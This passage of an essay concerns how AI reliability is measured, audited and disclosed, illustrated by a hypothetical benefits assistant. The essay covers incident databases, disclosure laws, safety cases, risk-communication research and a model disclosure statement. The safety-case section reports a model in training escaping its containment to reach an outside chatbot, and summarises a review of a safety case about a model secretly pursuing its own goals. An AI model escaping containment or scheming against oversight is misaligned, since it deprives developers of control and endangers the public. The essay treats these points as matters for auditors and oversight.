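Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of AI failures, mostly from news reports. They are good for finding out what can go wrong. An agency planning a benefits assistant could search them for cases where chatbots invented rules or revealed private data, then test its own assistant for those failures.

The number of entries is a poor guide to how often a failure happens, because it depends on three quantities:

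entries = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Suppose the assistant makes 3,650 grave errors in its first year, and 0.2% of them, about seven, reach a database. A newspaper then runs a series on the assistant, more claimants come forward, and the recorded share rises to 2%. Even if the agency halves the number of grave errors that year, the database gains about 37 entries, so the assistant has become safer but has five times as many recorded errors as in its first year.

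The share of failures recorded also varies by type of failure and by company. Reporters are more likely to cover a strange reply from a famous chatbot than a wrong benefit amount from an obscure one. People who never learn that an answer was wrong can't report it. Several articles about one event can also become several entries if editors don't merge them. A count can therefore be too low overall, because most failures go unreported, and still overrepresent the kinds that make good stories.

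Pan and colleagues therefore use incident accounts only to classify causes, and they recommend registries that publish exposure alongside incidents. Readers could then calculate a rate of reported incidents, but to get a failure rate they would still have to estimate the share that goes unreported.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Laws can force companies to report failures they would rather keep quiet. But most of the main rules require companies to report incidents or accuracy measures without also reporting how much the AI was used.

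| Rule | What companies must disclose | When | Exposure data required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use; serious incidents, to national authorities | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products; incidents generally within 15 days, sooner for deaths and some others | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; the duty already applies | No |
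| EU Digital Services Act | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | Every year, or every six months for the largest platforms | Partly: the number of moderation decisions, but not all the content checked |
| NHTSA's standing general order on crashes | Certain crashes involving automated driving systems | Within five days for the most severe, monthly for many others | No |
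| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that decides claims would be high-risk, but one that only explains the benefit rules might not be. Even for a high-risk system, the accuracy figure may come from a test set, so a reader wouldn't learn how many claimants received wrong answers.

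The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an error rate from live operation. It also makes the largest platforms break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language and pay for an independent audit every year. The language breakdown would show whether a moderation system works well in English but badly in Estonian. But a platform that reports only mistaken removals can look accurate while missing most of the content that breaks its rules, so readers need to check which kind of error the figure covers.

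NHTSA's order gives outsiders a list of crashes that doesn't depend on a company's own safety report. But it doesn't require companies to report mileage, so IIHS had to use Waymo's own figures.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and concerns much larger harms. According to TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as the foreseeable possibility of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

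The benefits assistant could make 3,650 grave errors a year without coming near that threshold, because each would harm a different household. A company could therefore truthfully state that it had no legally reportable incidents while its product did serious harm every day. Regulators could make the reports far more useful by also asking for the exposure over the same period and the number of cases the company checked.

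### Safety cases

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no failures to count. A company can instead publish a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used such documents. A short one for the benefits assistant might have three parts:

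- *Claim:* For the next three months, the current version will give claimants no more than one grave error a day.
- *Argument:* The assistant drafts at most 100 grave errors a day, and a separate check blocks at least 99% of them.
- *Evidence:* Caseworkers have graded a random sample of drafts, the check has caught planted errors, and logs show that it ran on every reply.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge. A *defeater* is a doubt that could undermine a safety case. In this example, the assistant and the check might use the same outdated rules, or planted errors might be easier to catch than real ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an open defeater as a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail. A case that lists several open defeaters may well deserve more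 trust than one that lists none.

OpenAI has begun to adopt the approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company would control models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the model.

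The same report shows why an auditor should test the whole chain of safeguards. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its containment. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case that cited only the 35-second figure would leave out almost all of the delay.

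Outside reviewers have already tried to check one published case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Its argument was that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts. They praised its clear structure and open tests but found important gaps:

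| What an auditor should demand | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | It was unclear whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model |
| A definition of the harm | The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold |
| A description of the system and its users | "Internal deployment" might have meant a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
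| An expiry date, or events that end the case | The case didn't explain what behaviour would make it invalid, though developers were working to improve some of the abilities it ruled out |
| Evidence for each step of the argument | The claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm rested mainly on intuition |

The reviewers answered that last claim with two counterexamples, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The Knight Capital release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a single bad change from causing enormous damage, even when nobody is hiding it. Because both were accidents, they don't show that Gemini could have carried out deliberate sabotage.

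In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to using safety cases to decide when AI development should stop. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and that commercial pressure would turn their verdicts into a "stamp of approval".

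This is a serious problem for claims about the most advanced models, and it is one reason Anthropic's choice of words in 2025 was sensible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that this level met a limit set in advance. The problem is less serious for the benefits assistant, since an auditor can recheck most of the evidence by grading replies and planting errors. In either case, she should mark which steps of the argument rest on measurements she has repeated, which rest on the company's word and which rest on judgement. Her contract should also let her publish that the argument did not convince her.

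## What overseers and the public need to be told

A reliability claim can omit the figure a reader needs even if an auditor has confirmed every figure in it. A chart of the assistant's worst weeks doesn't help a claimant decide whether to trust a reply about her rent, and an insurer can't set a premium from the chance that one reply is wrong.

### Five readers and their decisions

| Reader and decision | Figures to put first | Why | Figure that could mislead |
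|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator deciding whether to halt the service | Serious and grave errors since the latest change, and the time staff need to stop a fault | A halt prevents only future harm | The yearly error rate, which months of good service keep low |
| An organisation buying the service | Error and refusal rates on requests like its own | Its users may ask harder questions than other customers' users do | The supplier's average across all customers |
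| An insurer facing simultaneous claims | The largest loss one fault could cause, and the suppliers its customers share | Many claims could arrive at once | The average claim per customer |
| A claimant relying on one answer | The error rate for people like her, and a way to check the answer | She bears the risk of her own case | The national error count |
| A voter judging the whole deployment | Errors by severity, the baseline, and who bears the errors | The choice affects everyone | A rate or a count alone |

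The regulator also has to consider what would replace the assistant. If caseworkers would get 0.3% of the same requests wrong, halting the assistant reduces wrong answers only when a fault has pushed its error rate above 0.3%, three times its usual level. Serious errors need a separate comparison, because a fault could make them much more common while barely changing the overall error rate.

Buyers may need figures that nobody else wants, such as how much an AI agent's costs vary when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation because unpredictable costs make budgeting hard.

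For the insurer, shared faults can matter more than the average loss. Suppose it covers 100 agencies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £10 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year whether or not the claims are linked. If the claims are independent, the chance of owing £50 million or more in a year is about 0.3%. If all the agencies use one model and always fail together, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer will owe £1 billion at once. The insurer could cap its total payout for any single fault, but the agencies would then bear the rest and would need to know that.

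### Individual and societal risk

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes individual concerns as how people see a hazard affecting them and the things they value. Societal concerns are about threats that could provoke a political response and damage trust in the institutions meant to protect people. *Societal risk* is a narrower term for the risk that a single event kills many people.

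HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable risk is a one in a million chance of death a year. It treats a chance above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable when the risk is imposed on members of the public. Between those levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE says it still relies on this framework, which dates from 1988.

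Regulators may need to act on a risk even when it is low for each person. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which was below the broadly acceptable line. Gas accidents still caused public concern, especially where landlords had endangered tenants by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity.

The agency can look at the assistant's grave errors in both ways. For individual risk, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* considers hypothetical people at greatest risk, so the average claimant is not enough. All the values here are invented:

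| Risk | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To an average claimant | 20 requests × 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 per application |
| To a claimant with a complicated case | 200 requests a year × 10 in a million | 1 in 500 a year |
| From one faulty update | 1.67 million requests in four hours × 100 in a million | 167 grave errors |

If an update like that happened once in ten years, it would add an average of about 17 grave errors a year to the usual 3,650, so the average claimant's risk would rise by less than 0.5%. But 167 households could lose their homes because of one mistake, and the public might stop trusting both the agency and the assistant. An exceedance curve that counts grave errors per event would show this risk.

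HSE's numerical limits cover deaths, so the agency can't apply them to lost homes. It would have to choose and publicly defend two limits of its own, one for the claimant at greatest risk and another for a single event.

### How people read small risks

The same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on its format. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed experiments that showed health statistics to patients and other members of the public. They found strong evidence that risks written as "1 in X" seem larger than the same risks written as percentages or as rates per 100 or 1,000. Sixteen findings showed the effect, some only under certain conditions, and six did not.

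The format of a statistic can have a large effect on how people judge it. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) reports an experiment in which 534 people saw the same growth rate as either "1 in X" or a percentage. In the "1 in X" group, 76.5% judged the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1% in the percentage group. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) compared four formats. Relative to a percentage, "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 percentage points, "x in 1000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30.

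Other results conflict with these. Ancker and colleagues list five findings that percentages and rates per 100 or 1,000 seemed equally large. *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment, found that "1 in X" raised people's estimates of small probabilities but lowered those of large ones. An older review, summarised in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (2023), reported that an event seemed less likely when its probability was given as a ratio in small numbers, such as 1 in 10, than as the same ratio in larger numbers.

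That last result fits *denominator neglect*, the tendency to notice the number of cases and overlook the total they came from. If people do this, "10 grave errors in 10 million answers" will seem worse than "1 in a million". Ancker and colleagues cite two well-known findings that worry depends more on the number of cases than on the total. But in four of five other comparisons, changing the numbers without changing the rate made no difference to how large a risk seemed.

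Words such as "common" and "rare" are a poor substitute for numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials on the side effects of medicines and found that such words led people to overestimate the risks.

Ancker and colleagues found that showing people uncertainty had no consistent effect on how worried they were or how much risk they perceived. Worry or perceived risk was higher in five of 12 comparisons, and the other seven showed no difference. The agency therefore has little reason to leave out its confidence intervals for fear of frightening readers.

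Most of this research concerns health, and none of the experiments tested AI error rates. Pighin et al. (2023) note that nearly all the evidence on "1 in X" comes from hypothetical scenarios, where nobody bears the consequences. The COVID-19 researchers suspected that the effect shrinks for very small risks, but their comparison went no lower than 0.1%. So we mostly have to guess how people react to one grave error in a million answers.

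### Britain's 1995 pill scare

A change in risk is even easier to distort than a single risk. "Wrong answers have doubled" and "wrong answers have risen from 1 to 2 in every million" can describe the same event. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that relative differences, such as "50% lower", make an effect seem larger than absolute differences do. Relative differences also have more influence on what people intend to do.

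In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins. About 1.5 million women took them. A later analysis, summarized by the Guttmacher Institute, found 37 to 41 cases a year per 100,000 women on the newer pills, compared with 20 to 23 on an older type. If the newer pills caused all of that difference, roughly 18 cases per 100,000, then 1.5 million women would have had about 260 extra clots a year.

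Thousands of women stopped taking the pill, although officials had advised them to finish the course and see a doctor. The Independent described a report that attributed 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions to the alert. Many doctors hadn't heard about the warning when worried patients began to call.

The Chief Medical Officer defended the decision in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, writing that three independent studies had found the doubled risk and that the overriding concern was women's safety. Some later researchers disputed the link, but the committee could hardly have ignored the evidence it had. It could, however, have put the absolute numbers first and told doctors before the press. Nobody can know how much that would have helped, because the wording, the news coverage and the lack of preparation all had their effects at the same time.

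Operators can exploit the same effect to make improvements sound impressive and harms sound trivial, by describing improvements in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. For example, an operator might report that errors are "down by half" but describe a doubling of grave errors as "an extra 10 grave errors in 10 million answers".

### Rules for wording

The research supports six rules, some more firmly than others.

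1. *Say who the figure covers and over what period.* *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for people who write medical decision aids, warns that "the chance is 10%" leaves the reader to guess.
2. *Use one base number for figures that people will compare.* "1,000 wrong answers per million from the assistant and 3,000 from caseworkers" is easier to follow than "1 in 1,000 and 1 in 333". Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate more easily with rates per 100 or 1,000 than with "1 in X".
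3. *Give the old and new rates before any percentage change.* This applies to good news as well as bad.
4. *Put a number beside every word such as "rare".*
5. *Round the numbers.* Ancker and colleagues cite one experiment in which extra decimal places made a risk seem larger.
6. *Tell readers what they can do.* In one study they cite, people perceived a lower risk of disease when they also read about ways to reduce it.

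These rules should make the figures easier to compare. If an agency instead tested several wordings and chose the one that worried people least, it would be managing its reputation.

### One headline rate or a profile

Rabanser and colleagues argue for a profile of twelve measures because a single success rate leaves out too much. Different users also need different measures. An auditor wants an agent to take the same steps every time, but a novelist using it for ideas may not.

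However, an operator with twelve measures can choose the most flattering one for its press release, and most claimants will read only one number. A single headline rate is easy to remember and to compare from year to year. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score themselves, although they advise users to look at the measures that matter for their own case.

The agency can publish both a headline figure and a short list of other figures if it chooses them in advance. The list could be the same every time and include grave errors and the largest joint event. The agency shouldn't combine the figures into one score, because a fall in spelling mistakes would then offset a rise in lost homes.

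### Whether a better average is enough

Waymo's supporters can cite far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts a good average safety record as a starting point but adds minimum conditions. He says self-driving cars must avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, follow road rules unless they have good reason not to, and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. They must not drive in ways that could lead a human driver to lose their licence, or shift substantial risk onto an identifiable group. He also asks companies to meet industry safety standards and to avoid making transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses.

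A car has to meet every condition, and an excellent result on one can't make up for failing another. Koopman illustrates this with an imaginary country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects the public to reject those cars despite the 30,000 lives saved.

The example doesn't show that the public would be right. Banning the cars would lead to about 82 more deaths a day. Koopman replies that saving lives overall is good, but that society may have to start with a system that saves somewhat fewer people and meets the other conditions. His example also offers a way to avoid the choice, because all the deaths share a pattern. Keeping the cars away from schools could save the children and preserve most of the benefit.

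If a safety measure moves risk to other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefits. A large enough benefit could therefore justify shifting some risk, whereas Koopman sets a limit that no benefit can override.

The same dispute arises over the assistant's performance in different languages. It makes fewer errors than caseworkers overall but three times as many as they do in Spanish, so it passes a test of the average but fails Koopman's condition on shifting risk. Sending all Spanish requests to caseworkers would meet the condition and cut wrong answers from 10,000 a day to 6,000. But at five minutes each, the million Spanish requests a day would take more than 10,000 caseworkers. If the agency can't afford that, it could send caseworkers only the Spanish questions that the assistant most often gets wrong.

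Setting minimum conditions for every group also makes false alarms more likely. If the agency checks 20 independent groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it has a 64% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one group is harmed. It should name the groups in advance and confirm any bad result with a new sample before changing the service.

### How much to disclose

The pill scare is an argument against careless disclosure, since even a well-meant warning can do harm. But silence may not prevent alarm. HSE describes a theory called the social amplification of risk, in which news coverage, dramatic images and arguments between experts can make a minor risk seem huge. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about individual victims make a risk seem more likely, so the agency should publish its figures before such a story appears.

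Disclosure can also encourage gaming. Once the agency publishes its error rate for the first week of every quarter, managers may put extra staff on the service that week. An overseer can prevent this by choosing the week at random after the quarter ends.

The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to give some details only to the overseer, but the number of people harmed rarely helps an attacker. If publishing even that number would reveal a flaw that engineers haven't fixed, the agency can delay publication and tell its overseer the date the delay ends.

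### A model statement for the benefits assistant

The agency can publish a short version for the public and give its overseer a longer one, with both drawn from the same data. Every value in the two versions below is invented. The public version could read:

> From 1 to 7 November 2026, the benefits assistant answered 70 million questions. About 1,000 of every million answers were wrong (probably between 800 and 1,300), meaning that they misstated a benefit rule, a deadline or an amount. We do not yet count answers that leave something out. We estimate that caseworkers would have got 3,000 in every million wrong. For questions in Spanish, the assistant got about 6,000 in every million wrong, and we estimate that caseworkers would have got 2,000 wrong. Of every 1,000 people who used the assistant throughout an application, about 12 got at least one wrong answer. About 630 answers that week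 could have cost someone more than £1,000 or left them without money for food or rent, and about 70 others could have led to someone losing their home or a similar loss. The largest fault of the past year misled about 21,000 people on 11 March, and we corrected the last of their cases on 9 April. If the assistant says you cannot get a benefit, or if you asked in Spanish, we recommend checking with a caseworker before you act on the answer. These figures come from checks by our caseworkers and apply to version 4.2. We will replace them by 1 February 2027, or sooner if we change the model.

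The overseer's version adds the evidence and the gaps. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Overseer version (all values invented) |
|---|---|
| Failure | A reply that misstates a rule, deadline or amount; excludes omissions |
| Operating conditions | Typed questions in English or Spanish from adult residents; excludes the telephone line and deliberate attacks |
| Exposure | 70 million requests, including those from 900,000 completed applications |
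| Error rate | 0.1% of requests (0.08% to 0.13%), or 56,000 to 91,000 wrong answers |
| Applications with a wrong answer | 1.2% (0.8% to 1.8%), from 24 found in 2,000 applications |
| Refusals | 4% of requests |
| Slight and moderate errors | About 63,000 and 6,300 |
| Serious errors | 630 (550 to 720): 504 confirmed, with 80 of 100 planted errors caught |
| Grave errors | 70 (50 to 95): 57 confirmed, with 81 of 100 planted errors caught |
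| Largest joint event, past 12 months | 11 March, version 3.9: old income limits gave 21,000 people 25,000 wrong answers. It began at 06:00; staff noticed at 09:30 and stopped it at 12:00. Error rate in the worst hour: 1.6% |
| Shared dependencies | The assistant and its automatic check use different models but the same rules database |
| Baseline | Caseworkers: 0.3% (0.2% to 0.4%), from blind answers to 9,000 requests in English and 10,000 in Spanish, weighted by traffic. Too few to give a baseline for grave errors |
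| Results by language | English: assistant 0.04%, caseworkers 0.3%. Spanish: assistant 0.6%, caseworkers 0.2% |
| Version | 4.2, in service since 12 October 2026 |
| Evidence for the error rate | A detector sorted 1 million random replies from all seven days; caseworkers labelled 2,000 that it flagged and 20,000 that it did not |
| Known weaknesses | Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones; one week may miss rare faults |
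| Renewal | 1 February 2027, or before any new model goes into full service; changes to prompts, rules or tools require a retest of whatever they affect |
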